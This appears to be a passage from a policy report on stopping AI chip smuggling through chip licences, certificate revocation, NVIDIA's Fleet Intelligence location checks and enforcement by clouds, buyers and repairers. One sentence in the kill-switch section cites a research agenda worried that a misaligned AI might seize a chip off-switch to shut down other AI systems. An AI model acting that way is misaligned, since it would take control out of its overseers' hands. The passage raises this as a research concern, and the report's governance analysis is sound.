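As they stand, these licences would do little to stop smuggling. They cover software, so NVIDIA would have to add a check on the chip's certificate before issuing one. An owner who runs whole GPUs with the ordinary driver and free AI software may never need a licence. A front company could also buy licences for an offline server just before sending the machines to a forbidden buyer, who could then use the licence file for nearly three years.

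### Licences for the chip itself

Several proposals would make the whole chip depend on a licence. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) describes a security module that would block a data-centre chip unless its firmware was up to date. Where the rules required it, the chip would also need a current operating licence from its maker or a regulator. RAND, an American research organisation, proposed a similar scheme called offline licensing, also in 2024. According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a chip with an expired licence would fall to 1% of its normal performance under this scheme. As a commercial precedent, RAND cited Intel On Demand, through which Intel sells customers the right to switch on extra processor features.

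*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides such a scheme into three parts: the licence, a meter that tracks how much of it the chip has used, and a mechanism that slows or stops the chip when the licence runs out. The meter could count hours, energy, arithmetic operations or data moved through memory.

Petrie's firmware design counts clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work, because every AI chip can already track them. The regulator signs a licence, a small file that names one chip, carries a licence number and allows, say, 10^15 cycles. A chip running at two billion cycles a second would use these up in just under six days. The chip accepts the licence only if the signature is valid, the licence names that chip, and its number is higher than any the chip has used before. The chip then records the number, so the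 owner can't reuse the licence, and starts counting down. When the count reaches zero, the chip stops and checks for another licence.

In 2024 Petrie estimated that a basic version might take three months to write and a sturdier one might take six, and that owners could install it on chips already sold. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a later design that needs new chips. It spreads thousands of small circuits across the chip, each controlling a simple but essential operation, such as addition or data routing. Each circuit generates its own nonce and allows its operation only after receiving a licence signed for that nonce. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up about 0.5% of an H100's area. An attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the logic beside them.

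Petrie and colleagues would instead put the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that controls everything going in and out. This "guarantee processor" could block the chip unless the owner installed a firmware update at regular intervals, such as every three months. Old firmware would then stop working by itself, and each update could carry a new revocation list.

None of this is close to general use. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make the hardware secure enough. Ansari cites the same range and adds four years for the new chips to become sufficiently widespread. If the work began now, they would reach that point between 2032 and the end of 2034.

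### A 90-day licence

If a chip receives a 90-day licence on day 0, smugglers divert it on day 10, and the issuer refuses to renew the licence, the chip can run for at most 80 more days.

The issuer can refuse to renew a chip's licence without knowing that the chip was smuggled. It can require every owner to prove at each renewal that the chip is still where it should be, perhaps through an inspection or a location check. If the owner can't provide the proof or doesn't reply, the issuer grants no licence and the chip stops working. Revocation, by contrast, leaves a chip in good standing until somebody produces evidence against it.

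If the issuer renews licences automatically, much of this advantage disappears, because a front company can keep applying for them and pass them on to the real user. The table shows how long the chip could run after being diverted on day 10, assuming that the issuer can't cancel a licence early and that, under automatic renewal, the issuer learns of the diversion a year later.

| Renewal policy | 90-day licences | 7-day licences |
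|---|---|---|
| Proof of location at every renewal | 80 days | 4 days |
| Automatic renewal until someone reports the chip | 440 days | 368 days |

Asking for proof makes a much bigger difference than shortening the licence, because with automatic renewal the main delay is detection, as it is for revocation.

The calculation also assumes that the chip can measure 90 days. A chip that counts clock cycles can't measure how long its owner left it idle, so the same licence would last more days if the owner used the chip less. Owners could also save up licences for later, so Petrie proposes that the regulator demand attestation that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more.

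Petrie's 2025 design would be stricter than it appears in the table. Each circuit's allowance returns to zero when the chip loses power, and a chip has no power while it is being shipped. A smuggled chip would therefore reach its buyer with no allowance and need a new licence before it could do anything.

### When the issuer fails

Honest owners would also depend on the issuer. If a cluster has 1,000 chips with 90-day licences that expire evenly through the period, and the operator renews each licence on its last day, a one-day outage of the issuer's service would stop about 11 chips. That may be enough to halt a training job that needs all 1,000 at once.

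Operators could renew 30 days early to keep their chips running through any shorter outage. But a chip that had just renewed would then have up to 120 days of permission, so smugglers would gain the extra month too. By contrast, if each licence lasted only a day and nobody could renew early, a two-day outage would stop every chip in the scheme.

Under Petrie's 2025 design, every chip would need new licences before it could restart after a power cut. A chip using the earlier firmware design also loses the rest of its current licence when the power goes off, although it could have spare licences in storage. Petrie recommends making licences last at least several days and planning to send replacements by satellite or on storage devices carried to the site if the network fails.

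If someone destroyed every copy of the issuer's signing key, the chips would stop permanently once their licences ran out. A thief with the key could write unlimited licences, making the restriction worthless. Petrie proposes keeping backups in several places to guard against loss, and requiring several independent parties to sign to guard against theft. A rule that any two of three regulators must sign would survive the loss of one regulator's key and the theft of one, which seems better than relying on a single key.

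NVIDIA lets customers connect as many as nine offline licence servers, so that another can take over if one fails. Local servers could also handle chip licences, but a server that could issue them by itself would be worth smuggling along with the chips.

### The kill-switch dispute

In the summer of 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a chip NVIDIA designed to sell in China under US export controls. Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, quotes a news report in which the regulator referred to "serious security issues". The regulator claimed that American AI experts had "revealed" that NVIDIA's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely. It also demanded documents about the alleged backdoor, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*.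 PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor* notes that the summons came after the United States lifted its restrictions on H20 sales.

As reported, the accusation relied on what American experts had supposedly revealed and did not identify a particular flaw. American experts had proposed location tracking and remote shutdown, and TweakTown reports that a US lawmaker had recently called for location checks and limits on when chips could boot. But these proposals for future chips are not evidence that chips already on sale have such features. In April 2026, Ansari still classed hardware off-switches as needing research and development.

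In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, denied that the company's chips had any such features and argued that they never should. He said a kill switch would be a single point of failure that hackers could exploit, in machines that include medical scanners and air-traffic radar. He compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

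The post also mentions the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with built-in access for the government. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposes mandatory location checks, adds that a researcher at AT&T found a serious design flaw in 1994 and that only one commercial phone ever used the chip. The Center fears that attackers who found a flaw in a disabling mechanism could use it against American and allied users, who would have the same chips. People could die if a disabled chip supported health care or critical infrastructure and had no backup.

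Part of NVIDIA's case doesn't apply to the main proposals. Reber objects to secret backdoors, but CNAS explicitly rejects secret monitoring, and Petrie and colleagues want anyone to be able to inspect their whole design. The worry about a single point of failure is a much stronger objection, and supporters of off-switches share it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda that includes building an off-switch for AI development, asks how to protect the switch from human hackers and from a misaligned AI that might use it to shut off other AI systems.

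NVIDIA's firmware signing key is already a serious point of failure because a thief could use it to sign harmful firmware, though the thief would still have to get that firmware onto each machine. Compulsory licences would add a real danger, because an attacker could stop lawful chips just by keeping the licence issuer offline for long enough.

Reber does accept optional software that the user controls, and supporters of location checks have quoted that concession in reply to NVIDIA. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* argues that a check based on a signal's travel time would show only a chip's rough location, and that the chip would keep working at full speed even if someone had moved it. It adds that the bill explicitly doesn't require a kill switch. This is a fair answer about location checks, and NVIDIA has since told many foreign cloud companies to run software that verifies chips'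 locations. But the argument doesn't defend compulsory licences, which are supposed to stop chips from working.

A revocation check in the driver might satisfy NVIDIA's conditions if owners could turn it off, but then the holder of a smuggled chip would do so. If owners couldn't turn it off, the check would be much like Reber's parking brake.

Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposed using easier exports as an incentive to add security features to chips. One way to qualify was to let someone sharply reduce a diverted chip's performance, for instance by revoking its operating licence. Under rules that BIS issued in January 2025, a company in many countries could import up to 1,700 H100-equivalent chips a year without an export licence. Burga would have cut that limit to 200 in places with a high risk of smuggling, but kept it at 1,700 for chips with approved security features.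 BIS later announced that it was withdrawing the wider framework behind those limits, but the same incentive could work under other rules. Burga would not have used it to sell chips to China or Russia, because a determined state might defeat the protections.

Designers could reduce the harm a switch might do. Petrie and colleagues suggest a "baseline ruleset" that would always allow some computing, such as work on small clusters, even without a licence. This could keep a hospital's scanner running while stopping a large diverted cluster. However, the baseline rules would be hard to correct if they contained a loophole. RAND's 1% fallback is simpler, but 1% of normal speed might not be enough for the scanner.

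Someone would still have to decide who can switch the chips off. Ansari thinks many states would refuse to give any one party that power, and considers this a bigger obstacle than the engineering. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. That would make abuse harder, but a government that wanted to protect a smuggler might then be able to block a refusal to renew a chip's licence. If the rule instead required several governments to approve each renewal, one of them might be able to stop a lawful chip by doing nothing.

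## Cloud providers, tenants and buyers

NVIDIA's drivers have no known revocation check, so for now a revoked chip's owner can lose only what other businesses and customers refuse to provide. A cloud provider can also refuse to use revoked chips that it owns. It can read their identities more easily than anyone else, but it loses the most by refusing them.

### Clouds that own the chips

The largest clouds, such as Amazon's and Microsoft's, can buy accelerators directly from NVIDIA, so few middlemen could sell them a chip with an undisclosed history. They can check every GPU on delivery and again after each repair, in case a contractor has swapped it. If they refused a revoked chip, they would lose only one part among many thousands, but they would rarely find one. Diversion seems more likely after a large cloud has sold a used chip to a dealer, when the cloud can no longer check it. A record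 of which certified chips the cloud sold, and to whom, would probably help investigators more than its checks would.

Neoclouds are smaller and more often buy through server makers and resellers. A neocloud might buy diverted chips without knowing it, or it might be a front for the smuggler. If a front company orders 4,000 chips for a data centre in Malaysia, installs 1,000 and sends the rest to China, the installed chips will pass attestation every time. The only sign of the other 3,000 is that they never report. NVIDIA faced a similar problem when it audited Megaspeed and couldn't at first find 50,000 chips. A useful check on neoclouds therefore has to look for missing chips as well as revoked ones, and NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence could in principle do both.

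### Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA introduced the tool in December 2025 as an optional service that customers would install themselves. NVIDIA promoted it as a way to save energy and spot failing parts, and stressed that it could read data from GPUs but couldn't change their settings. NVIDIA also offered early access to what seems to be the same service under the name GPU Health. The tool became generally available in May 2026, free to owners, operators and cloud tenants. As NVIDIA describes it, it works like this:

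1. The operator installs an *agent*, a small open-source program, on each machine and enrols the machine with NVIDIA's service.
2. The agent streams data to NVIDIA's cloud, including the GPUs' power use, temperature, workload and errors. It also reports which hardware and software the machine contains.
3. Once a day, or on demand, the agent collects signed evidence from each GPU and sends it to NVIDIA's remote attestation service, which returns a pass or a fail.
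4. The operator sees the results on a dashboard and can download a report on the whole fleet.

The report could be useful in an audit. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* describes an inventory in spreadsheet format, which anyone could edit, and says the service keeps data for 365 days by default. According to the *Fleet Intelligence* release notes, from version 1.5 an operator can request a PDF digitally signed by NVIDIA, so an auditor could detect later changes.

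The attestation service also checks certificate status, so a revoked GPU should fail its daily check. But NVIDIA describes the result as a simple pass or fail, and an operator who sees a failure may assume the firmware is out of date.

Attestation in Fleet Intelligence works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the two newest generations. The tool also monitors the H100 and, since version 1.4, the A100, but without signed proof of identity. For those chips NVIDIA must rely on what the machine's own software reports, and a dishonest operator could alter that software to report any serial number. Serial numbers can also be wrong by accident. Version 1.3 fixed a bug that gave duplicate serial numbers for GB200 GPUs.

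The evidence of location is harder to assess. In The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, an NVIDIA official said the software would estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communication with NVIDIA's servers. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if a reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the query was sent, the chip can be at most 1,000 km away. The official expected the software to be about as precise as other internet services.

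But the release notes up to version 1.6 don't mention a delay check, though NVIDIA may measure delays without documenting it. The location in NVIDIA's instructions is the "compute zone", a label for a data centre, state or country. According to NVIDIA's *Usage*, the operator can supply this label when enrolling a machine, so a smuggler could type "Singapore" for a server in Shenzhen. NVIDIA may have other evidence of location. Under the terms for a research version of its attestation service, it collects the caller's internet address along with certificates that uniquely identify the GPU. But a smuggler could disguise the address by sending the traffic through a machine in Singapore.

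An operator can withdraw a machine with a single command, and the agent then stops sending data. NVIDIA's dashboard shows when it last received data from each machine, so a sudden stop could prompt an inspection. But the data would also stop if the owner had retired the machine or lawfully sold it.

### The requirement of 30 November 2026

On 30 November, NVIDIA said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, which it had offered as an optional service less than a year earlier, so that they could verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. Nscale in Britain and Yotta in India, which NVIDIA lists among its cloud partners, would presumably have to use it. It's less clear whether the rule covers partners such as Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company that also rents out GPUs.

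NVIDIA said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, fewer than the 136,000 chips that Megaspeed alone imported. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) points out that NVIDIA gave no total for the GPUs in service, so the share the tool covers is unknown.

NVIDIA also left out most of what a neocloud would need to know:

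- *Start date.* It gave none.
- *Chip models.* It didn't list them. If the requirement covers the H100, NVIDIA will have to accept weaker evidence or extend attestation to it.
- *Refusal.* It didn't say what happens to a neocloud that won't install the tool.
- *Data sharing.* It didn't say whether BIS will see any of the data outside an audit.
- *Revocation.* It announced no link between a failed check and the revocation of a chip's certificate.

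Revoking a certificate automatically after a failed check would be a mistake, because old firmware or a faulty driver can also make a lawful chip fail. It would be better to follow the failed check with an inspection before revoking. NVIDIA's location-tracking software can't stop a smuggled GPU. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* suggests that the data might still help NVIDIA work out how the GPU reached its location.

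### Control over the next order

NVIDIA can probably best get neoclouds to cooperate by using its control over who gets new chips. Tom's Hardware reported in early November that providers in Southeast Asia already had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official partners. NVIDIA could similarly refuse partner status, or further chips, to any cloud that knowingly rents out revoked ones, but it hasn't announced such a policy.

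NVIDIA has reportedly also used its control over supply to limit how much cloud providers rent to Chinese companies. It had said it would not sell to customers that rented more than half their GPUs to Chinese companies, according to *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) instead describes a demand that foreign clouds earn 51% of their revenue outside China.

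Stan reports that two people told CNBC some sellers were refusing to supply neoclouds that would rent any capacity to Chinese companies. The refusals followed a US rule, in force since 19 November, that requires licences for overseas data centres giving Chinese companies large amounts of computing power. The sellers' response suggests that fear of breaking a rule can make them stricter than NVIDIA asks.

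Such conditions can also slow honest buyers. Richard Rudometkin, the International Computer Concepts executive who was willing to adopt Fleet Intelligence, told Martin that Malaysian customers who had already passed background checks now faced new compliance requirements under the US rules. He still supported extra safeguards if they got chips to the right people.

The threat to withhold supply works best when chips are scarce. After the US rule took effect, owners put thousands of NVIDIA's B300 chips up for sale, and B300 rental prices fell by about 7% in a month. A neocloud that can buy those chips from another owner has less reason to fear that NVIDIA will refuse to supply it.

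### Sixty-four revoked chips among 4,096

Suppose a neocloud has 4,096 GPUs in 512 servers. It runs attestation across the fleet and finds 64 GPUs whose certificates have been revoked, all in eight servers it bought from a reseller during a shortage. The figures that follow are illustrative.

The company should first confirm that NVIDIA has revoked the GPUs' own certificates and not the driver's, and find out why. If the keys have leaked, it must warn any customers who trusted those machines with private data. If NVIDIA revoked the certificates because somebody had diverted the chips, the company must decide what to do with the servers.

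At a rent of $3 per GPU-hour, each fully used GPU earns about $26,000 a year. Leaving aside legal penalties, the company has these choices:

| Choice | Direct loss | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep renting the chips to tenants who don't ask for attestation | Almost none | NVIDIA or a tenant finds out |
| Switch off the eight servers | $1.7 million a year in rent | The reseller refuses a refund |
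| Replace the chips | About $2.6 million, at $40,000 each | The replacements have the same problem |
| Sell the chips | The fall in their price | They go to a forbidden buyer |

The loss would be larger if the 64 GPUs were spare parts that engineers had installed in 64 different servers. A company that rents out only complete eight-GPU servers would have to take all 64 servers, or 512 GPUs, out of service. That would cost the company about $1.1 million a month until engineers could move the revoked GPUs together into eight servers.

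The company's contracts may create conflicting obligations. A tenant who has reserved the eight servers could claim compensation if the company takes them offline during a job. But a tenant whose contract promised confidential computing could also complain if the company kept them running, because they would fail attestation. The company could try to recover its money from the reseller if the sales contract guaranteed a lawful export, but that guarantee is worthless if the reseller was a shell company that has since vanished. A lender that accepted the chips as collateral may also want to know that they have lost value.

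NVIDIA could give the company a financial reason to switch off the revoked chips by threatening its next order. Suppose the company hopes to buy another 4,096 GPUs and make a profit of 50 cents per GPU-hour on them, or about $18 million a year. Switching off the revoked chips costs $1.7 million a year, so the company does better to switch them off if it sees more than about a 9% chance that keeping them will cost it a year's profit on the new order.

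The same threat would fail against a company that depended on smuggled chips. If 2,048 of its 4,096 GPUs were revoked, switching them off would cost it about $54 million a year in lost rent, three times the profit it hoped to make on the new order, so it would keep them running even if it was sure NVIDIA would find out.

Even the company with 64 revoked chips might expect to escape notice. If the chips were Blackwell GPUs enrolled in Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA's service should record 64 failures within a day. But the company could choose not to enroll the eight servers that hold them. NVIDIA might notice the omission if it had sold the servers to the company directly, but they came through a reseller, so its records would probably show a different buyer. To close this gap, NVIDIA or an auditor would have to count the servers in the building, not just compare the enrolled machines with NVIDIA's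 sales records.

### Colocation sites and rental marketplaces

A colocation operator provides space, power, cooling and network connections for other people's servers. It can see the machines and their labels, and it knows how much power they use. But it normally can't log in to them, so it can't send a GPU an attestation challenge without the customer's help. It could require a successful check before a customer moves in and ask for another each year.

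The customer could cheat by passing the challenge to a lawful GPU in another building. The answer would prove that a genuine chip had replied, but not that the chip was in the rack. Site staff could make this harder by watching the test and briefly disconnecting the rack's network, provided the verifier ran on a laptop connected directly to the server. But unless the laptop had its own connection to NVIDIA, it couldn't check the current revocation status until after the test.

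A colocation site could be a powerful enforcer because every chip needs electricity, and moving a large cluster can take weeks. But a site that refused a customer would lose rent until it filled the space, and might owe damages if the refusal was wrong. A site that doesn't want to know what is in its racks can also avoid asking. Its power readings might still make it hard to believe that the site didn't know, for example if a customer who claims to run ordinary office servers uses as much electricity as a large AI cluster.

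A rental marketplace lists machines that belong to many hosts, usually for a commission. It can run software on a host's machine before listing it, so it could require attestation then and again at the start of every rental. Targon, the network described earlier, requires attestation from machines it doesn't own. But a marketplace that required it from every host would have to reject consumer cards such as the RTX 4090, which can't provide the same proof. If it exempted those cards, a host with a revoked H100 might try to disguise it as a consumer card.

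Losing one host costs a marketplace very little, so it should be more willing than a cloud provider to refuse a few revoked chips. The main danger is that the hosts will move to a rival that doesn't check for revocation. An agreement among marketplaces would help, though new ones could still stay out of it and attract the rejected hosts.

### Tenants with something to lose

A tenant who reserves 1,000 GPUs for two years and pays part of the rent in advance has more reason to check them than one who rents a single GPU for an afternoon. If the cloud provider later has to withdraw the 1,000 GPUs, the tenant may lose months of work and have to recover the money from a company in trouble. A tenant who loses a GPU rented for an afternoon can rent another and restart the job.

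This tenant could ask for an attestation report on each machine before paying, and for a refund or replacement if NVIDIA later revoked a chip. Fleet Intelligence is free to tenants, so a tenant with enough control over the rented machines could also follow the daily results. A cloud provider could still use good chips for the test and supply others afterwards, so the tenant would need to repeat the check on the machines that run its jobs. As Intel explains, GPU evidence comes from the driver on the server where the GPU is installed, so a tenant who rents only a finished service, such as answers from a chatbot, depends on the provider for that evidence.

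Even a long-term tenant has no selfish reason to check whether chips were diverted unless it expects someone to enforce the revocation. If revoked chips always keep running, the tenant can lease them cheaply for two years without losing access.

### Second-hand buyers

A second-hand buyer has a better reason to check than most tenants, because the buyer keeps the chip and bears any fall in its value. If NVIDIA refused to repair or support revoked chips, or large clouds refused to buy them, a careful buyer would want to know before paying. The check is worth making when

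*chance that the chip is revoked × loss if it is > cost of checking*

If one in 100 used GPUs priced at $25,000 is revoked, and revocation reduces a chip's value by $5,000, checking a chip saves the buyer $50 on average. An attestation request should cost far less than that for a GPU that is already running. Even a modest penalty for owning a revoked chip could therefore lead many buyers to check. Persuading a cloud provider to switch off hardware it has already bought would be much harder.

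A label or a copied certificate proves little, so the seller has to let the buyer test the GPU itself in a working server. For a large purchase, an independent tester could run the test while a third party holds the payment.

A clean result means only that NVIDIA hasn't revoked the chip yet, so the buyer would also need the chip's sales history and a promise of compensation if NVIDIA revoked it later. As with the neocloud's reseller, that promise protects the buyer only if the company that makes it is able and willing to pay.

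The surge in B300 sales may let buyers insist on these terms, since they can more easily walk away. Stan reports that Asian data centres are courting American buyers, who may worry more than most about a chip's export history. But lower prices for revoked chips could also do harm by shifting those chips to buyers who plan to run them privately and never resell them. If lawful buyers will pay only $20,000 for a revoked GPU that would otherwise cost $25,000, a company that doesn't care about the revocation can outbid them at $21,000 and still save $4,000.

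## Diverted chips in closed private clusters

A company that buys smuggled chips to train its own models may never rent them out or sell them on. The clouds, tenants and second-hand buyers who could refuse a revoked chip would then never come across it. The case against revocation is most persuasive for a closed cluster like this, a private installation whose operator controls every machine and need not contact outside services. It goes roughly as follows:

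1. The operator owns the machines, so no cloud provider can withdraw them.
2. It runs its own models, so it doesn't need anyone else's decryption key.
3. The machines contact no outside verifier, so nobody outside learns that a chip in the cluster has been revoked.
4. The operator has no tenants who check the chips.
5. So nobody refuses the operator anything, and revocation has no effect.

The premises don't fully support this conclusion. A cluster also has suppliers, and one of them might check a chip before helping its owner. Revocation might also affect the operator without an immediate refusal, for instance by making the chips harder to sell later. Still, if the premises are mostly true of the clusters where smuggled chips end up, revocation will do little there.

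### How well real clusters fit the argument

The closest known case is DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* cites six people who said the company was using several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) reports that the chips first went to data centres in countries allowed to buy them and passed an inspection there before leaving for China. NVIDIA called the alleged scheme "farfetched" and said it had seen no substantiation, according to *DeepSeek Accused of Using Smuggled NVIDIA Chips*.

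A senior US official later gave a similar account. In Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), the official said that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips, which were probably in its own data centre in Inner Mongolia, but wouldn't say how the government knew. Both accounts rely on unnamed people and may share sources. If both are right, DeepSeek fits the first two premises well, since it was using the chips in its own data centre to develop its own model.

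Other operators have given lenders a claim on their machines. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that Shanghai Shuoyao pledged Blackwell hardware, including a 72-chip GB300 NVL72 rack, for a bank loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million). A second company at the same site, Shanghai Kezhan, described a Blackwell server when it borrowed 90 million yuan from a leasing firm owned by a local government agency. Stan's *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (2026) reports that Kezhan also listed 32 servers with H200 chips.

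A careful lender might ask for a clean attestation report before accepting chips as collateral if revocation reduced their resale value. But both of these lenders accepted hardware that the United States restricts, and a Shanghai government agency is unlikely to enforce American export rules. It isn't clear whether Shuoyao and Kezhan kept the chips for their own use or rented them out.

Any operator can make the third premise true, since attestation is optional on NVIDIA's GPUs. But some restricted chips in China are on networks that outsiders can observe. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that in October 2026 an Israeli security firm, Lava, identified 32 of these chips but couldn't tell where they were located. Lava's discovery shows that a diverted chip may be visible from outside, but not that anyone would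 refuse it service.

A closed cluster can serve millions of customers without any of them checking its chips. DeepSeek, for example, offers its models to the public, but a chatbot's users see no evidence about the GPUs that run it. The operator can therefore earn money from diverted chips without revealing the chips' identities.

### Repairs and other outside needs

Chips break, so even an isolated operator will eventually need repairs. Around a dozen small companies in China offered to repair advanced NVIDIA chips by mid-2025, according to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025). Most of their work was on the H100 and A100. One company in Shenzhen could repair up to 500 chips a month and had a test room with space for 256 servers to imitate a customer's data centre. It charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per chip. Another could repair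 up to 200 a month, for about 10% of the chip's original price. The trade is legal in China, where tenders show that the government and the military have bought banned chips.

Whether these workshops can keep a large cluster going depends on how often its chips fail. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) estimated that about 5% of A100s fail each year in heavy use. The A100's specification implies a rate of just under 1%, but CNAS multiplied this by about five because GPUs in Titan, an older supercomputer, had run only about a fifth as long between failures as specified. People in the Chinese trade told reporters that a GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, which implies an annual failure rate of roughly 20% to 50%.

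A cluster of 10,000 chips would therefore need between 500 and 5,000 repairs a year. The two workshops together could do 8,400. At $2,800 each, 5,000 repairs would cost $14 million, or about 6% of the price of the chips if they cost $25,000 apiece. That wouldn't stop a company that badly wanted the computing power. Repair capacity might be a bigger problem for the country as a whole. Even at a 5% failure rate, the chips in Epoch AI's median estimate of diversion would need about 23,000 repairs a year. That is nearly three times what these two workshops could do, although about ten others share the work.

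NVIDIA argues that using restricted products without its approved hardware, software and support is a "nonstarter, both technically and economically". The repair trade is good evidence against this, at least for the H100 and A100. There is less evidence about Blackwell. A small workshop may find a 72-chip rack much harder to repair than a single H100, so NVIDIA's argument may be stronger for Blackwell.

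Even if outside service mattered a great deal, revocation might add little to existing restrictions. NVIDIA can't legally repair or replace restricted chips in China, whether or not their certificates have been revoked. Revocation would make more difference in other countries, where NVIDIA usually replaces defective GPUs under a warranty that normally lasts three years. NVIDIA could check each returned chip against its revocation records and refuse to replace any whose certificate had been revoked.

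There is little public evidence about how operators of smuggled chips get drivers, technical support or paid software. The table therefore rests partly on judgement, especially for those three needs.

| Outside need | How strongly it binds | What revocation could add |
|---|---|---|
| New drivers and firmware | Weakly at first, more as new AI software stops supporting old versions | A refusal, if NVIDIA built in a check |
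| Repairs | Weakly for older chips, perhaps more for Blackwell racks | Little in China, more where NVIDIA still offers service |
| Replacement chips | Strongly if the cluster is to keep its size or grow | Nothing, unless someone has revoked the replacements too |
| Spare parts | Weakly, since workshops salvage parts from dead boards | Little, since most parts don't carry the GPU's identity |
| Technical support | Moderately for a large new system, weakly for an experienced team | Little in China, where official support is already unavailable |
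| Software subscriptions | Strongly only if the operator depends on paid software | A refusal, if the licence server checked the chip |
| Loans | Moderately, if the operator borrows against its chips | A smaller loan, if the lender cares about revocation |
| Outside customers | Weakly, because they buy the model's answers | Little, unless they rent the chips and ask for attestation |
| Resale | Hardly at all until the operator wants to sell | A lower price, if buyers expect later refusals |

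The operator probably needs more chips above all else. Revoking the certificates of its existing chips doesn't stop it from buying more, because each new chip has its own certificate. Export controls and pressure on suppliers do interfere with new purchases, whether or not the operator ever checks a certificate.

Of a closed cluster's other needs, drivers are the most promising place to enforce revocation, because NVIDIA writes them and every operator uses them. But an operator could keep using an old driver, and the new ones have no known revocation check.

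### How much diverted computing revocation reaches

A simple model helps to compare closed clusters with commercial clouds:

*share of diverted computing affected = share that ever meets a checking party × share of checks made × share of failures that end in refusal*

A checking party here means someone who could check the chip's status, even if they don't bother. Each share applies only to the computing that got through the step before. The figures below are an illustration, not estimates from data:

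| | Closed cluster | Commercial cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Share that ever meets a checking party | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| Share of checks made | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Share of failures that end in refusal | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Share affected | About 1% | About 65% |

Better checking hardly helps in the closed cluster. Even if every outside party that dealt with one of its chips checked and refused it, revocation would affect only 5% of the computing, because the other 95% involves no outside party. To affect more, an enforcer would have to be able to block the operator's access to something it uses, as a driver check might.

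The figure for commercial clouds is optimistic for a different reason. It assumes that somebody has persuaded or obliged clouds and their tenants to check nearly every time. If they checked only one time in ten, the figure would fall from 65% to about 7%. Most tenants currently have little reason to ask whether a chip was diverted, so the lower figure may be closer to what would happen today.

The effect of revocation also depends on how many diverted chips are in closed clusters, and nobody seems to have published an estimate of that. With the figures in the table, revocation would affect about 33% of diverted computing if half of it were in closed clusters, and about 8% if nine-tenths were. The split wouldn't stay fixed. Suppose it starts out even, and half of the diverted computing in commercial clouds moves to closed clusters when clouds start refusing revoked chips. The share affected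 would then fall from 33% to 17%. The owners who moved would have lost some customers, but their chips would still be running.

The model counts a chip as affected even if the refusal comes near the end of the chip's life. If an operator uses a chip for three years of a four-year life and then fails to sell it, the refusal can prevent at most the last quarter of its use. If all the refusals in the closed cluster came that late, they would prevent about 0.3% of the cluster's total computing.

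### Resale value

Revocation might still make smuggled chips a worse investment. Suppose an operator pays $40,000 for a chip and expects to sell it for $10,000 after three years. If revocation would halve the resale price, and the operator thinks there is a 50% chance of it, the expected loss is $2,500, or about 6% of the purchase price. The loss would matter more to a dealer who planned to resell within months, when the chip would still be worth much more.

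Nobody has measured the resale discount on revoked chips, and there may have been no sales to measure, since no maker is publicly known to have revoked a diverted accelerator. The discount could be close to zero inside China, where buying and selling these chips is legal and GamersNexus found middlemen openly connecting buyers with suppliers. A Chinese buyer who plans to use a chip privately has no more reason to care about its certificate than the seller had. The discount would probably be larger for a chip that its owner hoped to sell to a cloud in another country, but owners who paid extra to get chips into China may rarely want to send them out again.

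### Leads from chips that resurface

There is better evidence that a resurfacing chip can help investigators. The GB300 rack in Shanghai came to light because its serial number appeared in loan documents. Bloomberg's reporters entered the number in a public warranty database and learned that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, had built the rack. Gigabyte then matched the number to a server it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). The company said it didn't know how the hardware had reached China.

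Gigabyte also believed it had since made smaller shipments to the same customer. It said it would stop supplying the customer if it found a breach of their agreement. A faster trace might therefore have kept some later chips from being diverted, even though it couldn't recover the first rack. There may be more such leads, since TechSpot cites a Reuters report that companies linked to the founder of Megaspeed had used up to $270 million of AI computing equipment to secure financing, much of it registered at the same Shanghai site.

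This supports keeping good records of chips, but it isn't evidence for revocation. The reporters used a serial number on the hardware, and the trace worked without anyone revoking a certificate. A private watch list at NVIDIA could produce the same leads. Publishing the revocation could even make investigations harder, since an owner who learned that a chip was listed would have a reason to hide it. It may be better to watch quietly at first and revoke once investigators have traced the supplier.

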